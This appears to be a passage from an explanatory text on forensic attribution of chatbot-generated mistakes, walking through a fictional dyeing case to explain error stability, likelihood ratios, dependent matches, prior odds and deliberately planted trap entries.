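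## How stable a mistake is: whether the model would make it again

If the dyer deleted the conversation, nobody can read the chatbot's original answer. The detective can only ask again and see whether the chatbot mentions Brenvale salt. One new answer is very little evidence, but many can be used to estimate the mistake's stability, *s*, the chance that a plausible request would produce it again.

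That definition covers two kinds of variation, which *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates using ideas from psychological testing. *Sampling stability* is how consistently a model answers when someone repeats a prompt (the text of a request) exactly. *Perturbation stability* is how consistently it answers when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. The detective needs to know both, because the dyer's exact wording was lost with the conversation.

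### What differs from one answer to the next

The random choice of tokens causes some of the variation. Setting the temperature to zero should remove that randomness, but models on a company's servers can still give different answers. *MEME* (2026), a test of how well AI systems remember changing facts, attributes this to rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is handling, to the way some models route text through different parts of the network, and to differences between machines. The detective should leave the temperature at its usual setting, because few people who want to dye a shirt change it.

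A prompt's wording can affect whether a model repeats an answer more than chance does. When the wording changed, the lottery numbers Grok 4.5 gave most often rose from 8% of its answers to 72%. The earlier conversation can also matter more than chance, because a model sometimes repeats its own mistakes. *HalluHard* (2026), a test that uses conversations of several turns, counted how many of the wrong references in each model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation. The share ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20% for GPT-5.2.

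Companies also place instructions, which the user normally doesn't see, before the user's message. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked two small models factual questions in many variations. Of the questions a model first got wrong, 36% drew a confident wrong answer under every variation. When the researchers included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%, because the models expressed doubt at least once. If a company adds such a line after the dyer's conversation, a stable mistake could disappear even though the underlying model is the same.

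A chatbot that searches the web is even harder to retest. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes an experiment in which a commercial research agent received the same prompt ten times. For a typical pair of its reports, the Jaccard similarity was about 0.12 for the organisations and other names they mentioned, and just over 0.01 for the web pages they cited. If the two reports had equal numbers of names and equal numbers of pages, about a fifth of the names in one would also appear in the other, but only about one in fifty of the pages. So if a chatbot took "Brenvale salt" from a web page, it may never find that page again when asked the same question.

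The model can change without the user noticing. *Ask Again* (2026) reports on repeated questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, most asked within a few minutes of each other. In 101 of 1,200 sets of answers, the label identifying the model differed within the set, usually for only one or two answers. The change of label had little effect on the answers, and their similarity did not depend on the number of minutes between them. A test done in one afternoon therefore probably measures one fairly steady system, but the months between the dyer's question and the detective's are a harder problem.

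### The resampling test

Without the log, an examiner could estimate *s* in five steps:

1. Write a range of prompts that the dyer might have used, before seeing any answers. The evidence can narrow the range, since a notebook in Polish suggests Polish prompts. No prompt should mention Brenvale salt, because the chatbot might simply repeat it.
2. Send each prompt many times, in a new conversation each time, with settings like the dyer's. Keep every answer.
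3. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Brenvale salt" and "Brenvale fixing salts" count as one mistake.
4. Divide the number of recipes that contain the mistake by the total number of recipes.
5. Report the result with a confidence interval, the range of values of *s* that fit the data reasonably well.

Suppose the examiner writes ten prompts and collects 40 recipes from each. The counts of recipes that name Brenvale salt, one for each prompt, are 14, 12, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 2, 0 and 0. The total is 64 out of 400, so *s* is about 0.16. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, puts it between 0.13 and 0.20.

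This interval is too narrow. The formula treats the 400 recipes as independent, but they come from only ten prompts, and the prompts clearly differ. A different ten might have given quite another total. The examiner should therefore treat each prompt's rate as a single observation. The ten rates have a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.125, and 2.26 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval from ten observations:

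```
0.16  ±  2.26 × 0.125 / √10   ≈   0.16 ± 0.09
```

The interval now runs from 7% to 25%. More answers to the same prompts would hardly narrow it, since even a million would leave it at about 8% to 24%. Spreading the same 400 answers over forty prompts, with ten answers each, would narrow it to roughly 11% to 21%. An examiner who can collect only a limited number of answers should use them to test new wordings.

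If a detective keeps asking the model the same question and first gets the wrong name on the 400th try, the model's estimated rate of making that mistake is about one in 400, provided that the detective reports the 399 failures.

For *s*, the examiner should leave out refusals, because *s* concerns what the dyer would have received if the chatbot supplied the recipe, and a refusal supplies none. Counting refusals can also make a model's mistakes look rarer. Churilov calculated in two ways how often five models invented packages. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned (5.0%) but the lowest share of answers with an invented name (2.2%), largely because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

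The grouping rule can also change the measured stability. If the chatbot recommends an invented salt in every recipe but makes up a new name each time, "an invented salt" has a stability of 1 and "Brenvale salt" has almost none. A broad group raises *s*, but it also raises *q*, because more recipes from other sources fit it. The examiner has to use the same rule to search the chatbot's answers and the reference set.

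A text search can find "Brenvale", but noticing that the rinse comes too early requires reading the recipe. AI systems that do this reading are inconsistent from one pass to the next. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one automated pass over a set of answers found only 36% to 41% of the hallucinations that a later audit confirmed. Three passes together found 71% to 80%, and only about 12% of those turned up in all three. If a checker caught 40% of the real cases and raised no false alarms, a measured *s* of 16% would mean a true value of 40%.

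### Mistakes that return and mistakes that don't

The closest thing to this test on a large scale comes from programming. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, randomly chose 500 prompts that had each led a model to invent a package name, and repeated each prompt ten times. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5. The researchers recorded how often the original invented name came back (the two middle rows follow from their figures by subtraction):

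| Times the name came back in ten repeats | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Ten | 43% |
| Two to nine | 15% |
| One | 3% |
| None | 39% |

Fifty-eight percent of the names came back more than once. About half of all the repeats reproduced the name, but this average describes individual names poorly, because most came back either almost every time or almost never.

Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of any one name's stability. At 95% confidence, a name that appeared in all ten could have a true stability as low as 74%, and a name that appeared in none could have a true stability as high as 26%.

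The experiment, like an investigation, starts with a mistake that someone has already seen once. This favours stable mistakes, because someone is ten times as likely to see a mistake that appears in every answer as one that appears in a tenth of them. If a mistake in a notebook came from a model, it was selected in the same way. But Spracklen and colleagues could repeat the exact prompt, and an investigator who has to guess the wording should expect fewer mistakes to recur every time.

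Two studies suggest how much a model's answers could depend on the wording of the question. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave multiple-choice tests to 16 older open models in several formats. On Med-HALT, a test of medical knowledge, they changed only the order of the options. Each model's overall score barely changed, but in five of the six models they report most fully, between 50% and 61% of the answers changed at least once. In the sixth, Llama 3 8B Instruct, 31% did. A request for a recipe has no real counterpart to the multiple-choice format, but it can be reworded. On another test, for which software reworded the text, around 40% of answers changed.

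With instructions that asked only for an answer, most questions that a model had got wrong stayed wrong under most of the variations that Kim and colleagues tried. Although 62% of the questions drew a correct answer under at least one variation, the typical one of these drew a correct answer from only 13% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model. A user who picked a wording at random would still usually have received a wrong answer, though perhaps not the same one each time. The study recorded only whether answers were right or wrong, but *s* depends on whether the same wrong answer recurs.

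In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked whether models repeated the same wrong answer. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly at a temperature of zero and drew 15 more answers to each at a moderate temperature. Software grouped the answers by meaning, treating two as the same if each implied the other. An error counted as *self-consistent* only if all 16 answers matched. The researchers compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, the largest about 70 times the size of the smallest. Bigger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

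This partly offsets the problem that better models leave fewer mistakes to match. Suppose that a small model makes 300 mistakes that vary and 100 that repeat, while a large one makes 100 of each. The large model makes half as many mistakes, but the repeatable share doubles from a quarter to a half. (Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes rather than successive generations, so the same may not hold for next year's chatbots.)

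### Whether stable mistakes are also shared ones

A good marker error has to be stable and distinctive, but perhaps few mistakes are both. If a model has no information about a salt's name, it must invent one, and it may invent a different one next time. If it gives the same wrong name every time, it probably learned the name somewhere. Rival models may have learned it from the same page, so the errors an examiner can reproduce may be the weakest evidence of which model was copied.

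Some of the evidence fits the idea that mistakes a model repeats are more likely to be shared. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, survived changes of format, whereas models often seemed to be guessing on Med-HALT. Popular myths are common on the web, so other models and people learn them too. Zheng and colleagues found widely shared confusions about real Rust components, and these were also frequent. One misused name, "thread", appeared 1,086 times. The package names that the models of 2026 invented most often were also the ones they were most likely to share.

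A mistake can also be stable because it is the obvious guess. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, in all three of its answers, gave baseball as the sport of Masahito Noto, who plays football. Another model guessing a Japanese athlete's sport might well answer baseball too.

Other evidence shows that the conflict between stability and distinctiveness is far from complete. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, meaning it repeated the same mistake every time, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them. This is the best direct measurement of the two properties together, but it overstates distinctiveness because it counts a mistake as shared only if the second model also made it every time. A rival model that writes "Brenvale salt" in one recipe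 out of three could still have supplied the notebook.

More rivals also mean more overlap. If a detective had to rule out five other chatbots, and each shared about a tenth of the suspected chatbot's stable mistakes, between 52% and 90% of those mistakes would still be unique to it. The percentage would be lowest if each rival shared a different tenth, and highest if all five shared the same tenth.

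Darshan and colleagues found that stability itself depends on the model. They drew three answers to each question from four small models, and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers matched. Between 16% and 77% of errors were repeated, depending on the model and the set of questions. Two of the models both failed on 347 questions. One of them, LLaDA, repeated itself on 248 of these, but the other, Dream, did so on only 67 of the 248. If a widely copied falsehood lay behind most repeated errors, the two should have been stable on more of the same questions. (Dream repeated itself less in general, which explains part of the gap, and the study doesn't say how often the two models repeated the same wrong answer.)

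The often-quoted figures from Spracklen and colleagues don't establish that the same mistakes are both persistent and specific to a model, because the researchers measured the two properties separately. They report that 58% of invented names came back more than once and that 81% of distinct names came from only one of their 16 models, and conclude that these mistakes have both properties. But the 81% counts every name once, however common it was, whereas common names were more likely to be among the 500 they retested. The 19% of names that several models shared could therefore include most of the persistent ones. The researchers could settle this with their existing data by checking how many models produced each of the 500 names.

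A model that had memorised something odd could make a stable mistake that other models don't make. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, distinguish *transient* hallucinations, which change each time the model answers, from *stubborn* ones, which don't. They suggest that a model learns a well-attested fact from many different texts, so small disturbances don't change its answer, while a stubborn error comes from a few unusual or faulty examples. To test this, they measured how sharply a model's fit to its own answer worsens when its internal numbers change slightly. Stubborn errors were about 2.5 times as sensitive to these changes as true facts.

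When a model memorises an oddity from a page in its training data, the resulting mistake is stable. Whether it is also distinctive depends on whether other companies trained their models on the same page. Two companies' models may memorise different oddities, which gives each its own stable mistakes, or they may memorise the same one, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did with "vegetative electron microscopy".

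Stable mistakes are therefore often shared between models, but not always. Popular myths, natural confusions and obvious guesses tend to be both stable and shared. Arbitrary details can be stable and specific to one model, but an examiner can't tell which ones are without giving the same prompts to rival models. All of these measurements come from short factual questions or computer code, and nobody appears to have made them for protocols.

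### Models that no longer exist

The resampling test assumes that the examiner can still query the model the dyer used. Chatbots change often, and companies eventually withdraw old versions. Even a careful researcher can be unsure which version they tested, as Churilov's experiment shows. DeepSeek's service offered its current model under a general name, which in April 2026 was supposed to mean DeepSeek V3.2. Data returned during the same period identified the model as "deepseek-v4-flash", so the model behind the name may have changed during the experiment or shortly after.

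Some companies let programmers request a specific version of a model, identified by a date in its name. Churilov used such versions of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so other researchers can request the same ones for as long as the companies run them. People who use a chatbot's website usually get whatever version is current.

To repeat the dyer's conversation, an examiner would need the model's *weights* (the numbers that training produced), the company's hidden instructions from that month, the usual settings, and any filters applied to the answer. If the chatbot searched the web, the examiner would also need the pages as they were then. A company that has kept only the weights can therefore recreate the original system only approximately.

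Models that people download are easier to preserve, since thousands of copies may exist, but the examiner still has to find the right one. Many users run compressed copies that fit on an ordinary computer, and Spracklen and colleagues tested such copies for that reason. Compression might change how often a borderline mistake appears, so the file on the suspect's computer is the best to test.

If the old version is gone, testing its successor can suggest that the older model made the mistake, but it can't establish a figure for *s*. A mistake can survive from one generation to the next, as "vegetative electron microscopy" did, but it can also appear for the first time in the newer model. If today's chatbot writes "Brenvale salt" in 16% of its recipes, last year's may have done so in 60% or in none. The successor may even have learned the name from pages that quoted the earlier chatbot. Investigators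 who suspect a particular chatbot should therefore test it at once and ask the company to keep the version that was running when the suspect could have used it.

### When the log turns up

A recovered log makes most of this work unnecessary. If the chatbot's stored answer includes Brenvale salt, the chance that the dyer received the mistake rises from *s* to nearly 1. It stays below 1 only because someone may have altered the log or used the dyer's account.

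If the log contains the whole conversation and the name isn't in it, the dyer didn't get the name from that conversation, however stable the mistake is. The dyer may still have gotten it from a conversation under another account.

Police may recover the dyer's prompt without the answer, for example from a draft saved on the dyer's phone. The examiner can then drop the other nine prompts. If the dyer used the prompt that produced Brenvale salt in 14 of 40 recipes, *s* is about 35%, with an interval from 22% to 50%. If the dyer used one of the two prompts that never produced it, *s* is at most about 7% by the rule of three, even though the average over all ten prompts was 16%.

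## Weighing one matching mistake, and several

The detective now has three numbers: how often the chatbot makes the mistake (*s*), how often a user keeps it (*c*), and how often it turns up in protocols from elsewhere (*q*). Forensic scientists combine such numbers into a *likelihood ratio*. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) defines it as the probability of the findings under one explanation divided by their probability under a stated alternative. Here the first explanation is that the dyer copied the recipe from the suspected chatbot, and the alternative is that the dyer got it somewhere else. If the ratio is 1, the match doesn't help choose between them. If it is 100, the match is 100 times as probable with copying as without it. A ratio below 1 counts against copying.

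*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) applies the idea to disputed texts, and calls the top of the fraction similarity and the bottom typicality. A detective struck by a match has usually noticed only the similarity.

### One mistake

Suppose that a chatbot recommends an invented product, "Ostrel powder", in 40% of its cotton-dyeing recipes, and that 70% of the people who receive the name write it down. Suppose also that the name appears in one in 1,000 notebooks from dyers who used other sources. Of 1,000 dyers who copy a recipe from this chatbot, 400 receive the name and 280 write it down. Fewer than one of the other 720 would pick it up elsewhere, so about 281 of the 1,000 notebooks name Ostrel powder. The likelihood ratio is 281 in 1,000 divided by one in 1,000, or about 281.

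In symbols:

```
LR  =  (sc + (1 − sc) × q) / q
    =  1 + sc × (1/q − 1)
```

The product *sc* is the chance that the dyer received the mistake from the chatbot and kept it. The second term on the top line covers dyers who copied from the chatbot but got the mistake elsewhere.

Every input here and below is illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured *s*, *c* and *q* for the same mistake in any real protocol.

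The formula also assumes that a dyer who copied from the chatbot but didn't keep its mistake had the ordinary chance *q* of finding it elsewhere. The value of *c* must be for the kind of document that police found, since a first draft keeps far more mistakes than a finished recipe. The formula also assumes that the dyer received only one answer. A dyer who got three independent answers from a chatbot that makes the mistake 16% of the time had a 41% chance of seeing it at least once.

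Three mistakes, all with *c* = 0.7, show how differently the inputs can combine:

| Mistake | *s* | *q* | Ratio without a log | Ratio if a log contains the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented product (Ostrel powder) | 0.4 | 0.001 | 281 | 700 |
| Common slip ("tablespoons" for "teaspoons") | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random odd number ("soak for 43 minutes") | 0.002 | below 0.01 | at least 1.1 | at least 70 |

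The chatbot makes the common slip more than twice as often as it names Ostrel powder, but the slip is almost no evidence of copying because one in five other recipes also contains it. Even if the chatbot always made the slip and every user kept it, the ratio would be only 5. The ratio can never exceed 1/*q*, where *q* is the share of other recipes that contain the mistake, so a common mistake is weak evidence however consistently the chatbot makes it.

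The odd number has the opposite problem. The chatbot writes "43 minutes" once in 500 recipes. The detective hasn't found it in any other recipe, but has searched only enough of them to show that *q* is below 1%, which means the ratio is at least about 1.1. The true ratio might be much higher. If *q* were one in 100,000, the ratio would be 141, but the detective would need about 300,000 independent recipes to show that.

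A log most strengthens the evidence from the unusual number. The chatbot hardly ever writes "43 minutes", but that no longer matters once investigators can read it in the stored answer. The chance that the dyer received the number rises from 0.002 to nearly 1, and the guaranteed ratio from 1.1 to 70.

Brenvale salt is much weaker evidence than Ostrel powder. With its earlier figures (*s* = 0.16, *c* = 0.8 in a first draft, *q* at most 0.019), the ratio is at least about 7.6. ENFSI advises examiners to vary uncertain inputs and check how the result changes. Varying *s* alone across its interval, from 7% to 25%, moves the ratio from 3.9 to 11. The kind of document matters more. In a successful dyer's final recipe, where only one name in twenty survives, the ratio drops to about 2, even after allowing for users of the rival chatbot who drop the name too.

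### How rare is rare enough?

An investigator can also run the formula backwards, by choosing a ratio R and asking how small *q* has to be:

```
q  =  sc / (R − 1 + sc)
```

For a ratio of 100 with *sc* = 0.28, as for Ostrel powder, *q* can be at most 0.0028. By the rule of three, the detective needs about 1,060 independent recipes, none of which mentions the powder, to show that with 95% confidence. The requirement depends heavily on how reliably the chatbot repeats the mistake. With *c* still at 0.7:

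| How often the chatbot makes the mistake | Clean recipes needed for a ratio of 10 | For 100 | For 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46 | 470 | 4,800 |
| 40% | 99 | 1,060 | 10,700 |
| 10% | 390 | 4,200 | 43,000 |
| 0.2% | 19,000 | 212,000 | 2.1 million |

For a rare mistake the ratio is roughly *sc*/*q*, so a mistake that the chatbot makes half as often has to be twice as rare elsewhere to carry the same weight. Rarity can therefore make up for low stability, and stability for low rarity, but only within limits. Stability can't go above 1, and even a mistake that the chatbot makes every time needs about 430 clean recipes for a ratio of 100. Rarity has no such limit in principle, but in practice the detective has a limited number of recipes to check.

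This requirement is hard to meet, because there may not be 1,000 independent protocols for an unusual procedure. The match might still be worth 100 or more, but nobody could show that by counting.

### The ratio depends on the alternative

Ostrel powder's ratio of 281 compares the suspected chatbot with sources that almost never contain the name. Now suppose that a rival chatbot also recommends Ostrel powder, in 10% of its recipes. The ratio between the two chatbots is:

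```
(0.28 + 0.72 × 0.001) / (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.001)  ≈  4
```

Users of both chatbots keep the name equally often, so the retention rate nearly cancels, leaving roughly 40% divided by 10%, or about 4. Searching another million recipes written by people would still give about 4.

Both figures are correct, but they are for different comparisons. The ratio is 281 if the only alternative is that the dyer used neither chatbot, and 4 if the only alternative is that the dyer used the rival. If 30% of other dyers use the rival and 70% use neither, the ratio against the whole group is about 13. A detective who reports 281 without mentioning the rival is giving only the comparison that most favors the prosecution.

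ENFSI warns that a likelihood ratio gives no information about explanations other than the two it compares, both of which may be false. It adds that an alternative as broad as "he has nothing to do with it" might produce the largest possible ratio. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) advises that when the suspect offers no account, the expert may have to use a plain denial as the alternative, but should state that this tends to inflate the ratio.

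A second chatbot may well make the same mistake. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. If two models make a mistake equally often, the ratio between them is 1, and on some subjects models may come close to that. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which answered a legal question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Those questions were multiple-choice, so there were few wrong options to pick from, but a match on such a mistake would do very little to identify the model.

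### Two matches may be worth less than one

Suppose the notebook also mentions the invented "Tarrow method". The chatbot uses that name in 30% of its recipes, people keep it 70% of the time, and 0.2% of other protocols contain it. On its own, this match has a ratio of about 106. Multiplying 281 by 106 gives a combined ratio of nearly 30,000, but this is valid only if the two mistakes occur independently of each other, both in copied protocols and in others.

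Geneticists routinely multiply ratios in this way. According to *Sensitivity of inferences in forensic genetics to assumptions about founding genes* (2009), they commonly use between 8 and 20 markers at once, generally from different chromosomes so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. The multiplication is valid if the markers are independent under each of the two explanations, but not if an unobserved cause affects several of them.

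In a recipe, the unobserved cause might be a hobby page that contains both inventions. Suppose half of the other protocols that name Ostrel powder also name the Tarrow method, because their writers used that page. The chance of finding both in a protocol from elsewhere is then 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005, rather than the two in a million we would get by multiplying their separate rates. If the chatbot makes the two mistakes independently, about 5.9% of the recipes copied from it contain both. The ratio for the pair is then 0.059/0.0005, or about 120.

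That is less than the 281 for Ostrel powder alone, so the second match weakens the case. Among notebooks that mention the powder, the Tarrow method also appears in half of those from other sources but only about a fifth of those copied from the chatbot. The two mistakes together suggest the hobby page more strongly than the powder alone did.

Dependence can also make the combined evidence stronger than the product of the separate ratios, if the mistakes tend to occur together in the chatbot's answers. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives a genetic example in which the separate ratios multiply to 163 but the exact calculation gives 302, so multiplying understated the evidence.

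There is reason to expect a chatbot's errors to cluster somewhat. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models become more likely to err when their context contains their own earlier errors. When researchers inserted more mistakes into a model's previous turns, its accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further, and larger models were no less susceptible. A recipe is a much shorter task, but the chatbot's earlier steps are still in its context as it writes later ones, so an error in step three could make an error in step six more likely.

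Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small models answer sets of test questions 30 to 100 times and checked whether some questions tended to go right or wrong together. Twelve runs with independently drawn answers showed no detectable pattern, though the test would usually have missed a cluster of only nine questions. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a round shared the same random numbers or the same worked examples in the prompt. The mistakes in one recipe share a prompt, so the result for independent answers doesn't carry over to them.

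An examiner can measure this part directly. In 400 fresh recipes, about 160 should mention Ostrel powder and 120 the Tarrow method. If the two are independent, about 48 recipes should contain both. If the examiner instead finds 110, the mistakes tend to occur together, and the ratio for the pair rises from about 120 to 270, which is still slightly less than the ratio for the powder alone.

The other half of the calculation, how often the two mistakes occur together in protocols from elsewhere, is harder to estimate. If one in 1,000 of those protocols names Ostrel powder, a reference set of 1,000 will contain about one example, which is too few to estimate how often the Tarrow method accompanies it. The examiner can search for a page with both names, but can't rule out that one existed and has disappeared. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that experts who wrongly treat observations as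 independent risk counting the same evidence twice. Because an examiner may be unable to show that rare mistakes are independent, it would be better to give the result under several assumptions about how they are related than to multiply the figures for each mistake.

### Mistakes that should be there

Suppose that the chatbot tells nine users in ten to rinse the cloth too early, and the notebook has the rinse in the right place. That is evidence against copying, and its weight is easy to calculate. The mistake is absent from a protocol of other origin with probability 1 − *q*. It is absent from a copied one with probability (1 − *sc*)(1 − *q*), because the dyer must have avoided getting it from the chatbot and from everywhere else. Dividing the second by the first gives:

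```
LR for an absent mistake  =  1 − sc
```

The rarity of the mistake cancels out of the ratio. With *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.7, the ratio is 0.37, so the absence is about 2.7 times more probable if the dyer didn't copy. With *s* = 0.4, the ratio is 0.72, so the absence is only weak evidence against copying.

Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, argue that forensic scientists too often dismiss the absence of a trace they looked for. The formula has the same structure as the one for a case in Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of…’*. A woman says a man attacked her and she spat on him several times, and he says they never met. Police arrest him twenty minutes later in the same T-shirt, and a laboratory finds only his DNA on it. The ratio is the chance that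 her spitting left no recoverable DNA. The chance that the shirt had no stray DNA from other people is the same under both stories, so it cancels, as *q* does for the dyer.

Taroni and colleagues add that if the man had changed his T-shirt immediately afterwards, the laboratory would learn nothing from the clean one. A dyer who tests a recipe and corrects it has done much the same. If only 5% of users keep the early rinse in a final version, its absence has a ratio of 0.955. The examiner can count a mistake as absent only if they can read the step where it should have appeared, so a missing page does not count.

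ENFSI says that an evaluation should generally include all the results, because assessing only those that fit a potential source isn't balanced. Suppose the notebook names Ostrel powder but lacks two slips that the chatbot makes 90% of the time. If the three findings are independent, the overall ratio is 281 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 38. Leaving out the two absences would overstate the evidence about sevenfold.

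Absences can be dependent too, and multiplying their ratios can then overstate the evidence that the dyer got the recipe elsewhere. If five missing mistakes were independent, each with a ratio of 0.37, their combined ratio would be 0.007, which is overwhelming evidence. But the 70% retention rate might mean that seven users in ten copy everything and three in ten rewrite the recipe so thoroughly that no mistake survives. Those three would all produce notebooks with no mistakes, so the combined ratio couldn't fall below 0.3, however many mistakes were missing.

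### Looking until something matches

So far the detective has started with a mistake in the notebook. Suppose the detective instead collects 200 odd errors from the chatbot's answers and searches the notebook for any of them. If each error occurs in 0.5% of protocols from elsewhere, the notebook of a dyer who has never used the chatbot will contain one of the 200 on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 63%.

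Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, works through a larger version. A surveillance system monitors 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But an innocent person matches five attributes on average, and a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

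A single reported match can involve many comparisons that are easy to overlook. In *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) describe an examiner who compares the marks on a cut wire with those left by a cutting tool. The examiner reports one conclusion, but sliding a 2-millimetre wire along two edges of a 15-millimetre blade involves at least 15 separate comparisons. At the 2% false-match rate they pooled from three studies, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98^15, or 26%. They want examiners to report how much they searched. A detective who accepts "Ostral", "Astrel powder" and "Ostrel salts" as matches for "Ostrel powder" has also made several comparisons, and should report that too.

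A likelihood ratio can account for a search through many errors if it includes every comparison. If the chatbot makes each of the 200 errors in 5% of its recipes, and users keep 70% of them, a single match considered alone has a ratio of about 8 in favour of copying. But a recipe copied from this chatbot should contain about eight of the 200 errors, and the notebook has one. Including the 199 absent errors changes the ratio to about 150 to 1 against copying, if the errors are independent. The result is less extreme if some users rewrite everything, but the one match still isn't evidence of copying from the chatbot.

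Statisticians have argued for decades about a related problem, in which police have one DNA profile from a crime scene and search a database for a person who matches it. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) recounts that in 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended dividing the likelihood ratio by the size of the database. In a search of 20 million profiles, a ratio of one billion would shrink to 50. Most Bayesian statisticians replied that the search doesn't weaken the evidence at all. (It also rules out everyone in the database who didn't match.)

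Pollanen answers that the two sides have different situations in mind. Chance matches between full DNA profiles are so rare that a larger database barely affects the value of a match, whereas a system that counts loose matches across many attributes soon finds many coincidences. A list of chatbot errors at 0.5% each is closer to the second situation.

### From a ratio to a probability

A ratio of 281 doesn't mean that the odds are 281 to 1 that the dyer used the chatbot. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this mistake the *transposed conditional*, also known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The ratio concerns how probable the match is under each explanation. To find how probable the explanations are, somebody has to say how plausible they were before the comparison:

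```
odds after the match  =  odds before the match  ×  likelihood ratio
```

Suppose police found a chatbot app on the dyer's phone and, before comparing any text, thought copying was as likely as not, so the odds were 1 to 1. The match raises the odds to 281 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

Now suppose that police found no sign of a chatbot, and that the suspected chatbot was one of 1,000 equally plausible sources. The odds before the match were 1 to 999. The same match, with the same ratio, raises them to 281 to 999, a probability of 22%, so the recipe probably came from somewhere else.

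The *island problem*, a standard puzzle in forensic statistics, shows why. Somebody on an island has committed a crime, and the culprit has a trait that each inhabitant has with probability *p*. Police find a suspect with the trait, and nothing else distinguishes the suspect from the *N* other inhabitants. *Forensic identification* (2012) gives the chance that the suspect is guilty as 1/(1 + *Np*). If there are 1,000 other inhabitants and one person in 1,000 has the trait, the chance is one half, because the police should expect one other inhabitant to have it.

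The starting odds must not include the match itself. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) describes a framework in which the decision maker starts with a probability based on information separate from the items being compared. If the detective suspected a chatbot only because "Ostrel powder" sounded like something a chatbot would invent, using that suspicion to raise the starting odds would count the same evidence twice, once in the odds and again in the ratio.

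Examiners often put their ratios into words. ENFSI and the Regulator each offer a scale, and the two don't quite agree:

| Match | Ratio | ENFSI's scale | Regulator's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number, no log | at least 1.1 | close to no support either way | no help |
| Common slip | 3.5 | weak support | slightly more probable |
| Brenvale salt, first draft | at least 7.6 | weak support | slightly more probable |
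| Ostrel powder, rival included | 13 | moderate support | more probable |
| Ostrel powder, rival excluded | 281 | moderately strong support | much more probable |
| Ostrel powder and Tarrow method, if independent | 30,000 | very strong support | above the top of the scale |

A ratio of 2.5 would count as weak support on ENFSI's scale and as no help on the Regulator's. The Regulator's scale stops at 10,000, and according to its guidance, a ratio above 1,000 is unlikely for a single observation without a large body of relevant, high-quality data. Nobody has such data for mistakes in protocols.

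"Moderately strong support" can easily mislead a listener who doesn't know the starting odds, since in the second case above it corresponded to a probability of 22%. A precise number can also mislead. Where the data are limited, the Forensic Science Regulator wants experts to give only an order of magnitude, so an examiner with a modest set of dyeing recipes would report "between a hundred and a thousand times more probable" rather than 281. An expert relying only on experience should use words alone, and nobody should convert those words into a number.

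## Mistakes planted on purpose, from trap streets to model outputs

"Brenvale salt" was an accidental mistake, so the detective had to estimate how often the chatbot writes it and how often other people do. A *trap* is a false detail that its maker deliberately puts into a work to reveal copying. The maker starts with better information than the detective had, because the maker knows that the detail is false, when it entered the work, and that it originated there.

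Suppose a publisher of dyeing manuals invents "Corvane powder" in March 2024 and prints it in one recipe. If the name appears in a rival's manual a year later, the publisher already knows that the name is an error and that its own manual came first. The rival is unlikely to have invented the same name independently. The main remaining question is whether the rival copied the manual directly or copied a website that had copied it earlier.

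### Publishers who showed copying and still lost

R. L. Polk put invented people and streets into its 1948 directory of Lebanon, Pennsylvania. A rival's 1949 directory had more than 47,000 names, including ten of Polk's imaginary people and four of its imaginary streets. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *RL Polk & Co. v. Musser* (1952), the judge concluded that somebody working for the rival must have copied those 14 names, since the rival had no evidence for any other explanation. (The traps took up 24 entries, because the directory listed each person twice. The judge counted each name once.)

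Polk lost anyway. The rival had sent 18 people from house to house, and they had collected 46,896 names. Its supervisor then used Polk's book to look for names they had missed. The supervisor usually visited the missing houses but, the judge found, sometimes just copied the entry. On a generous estimate, 225 names came from Polk, just under half of one per cent of the rival's book, which was too little to count as infringement.

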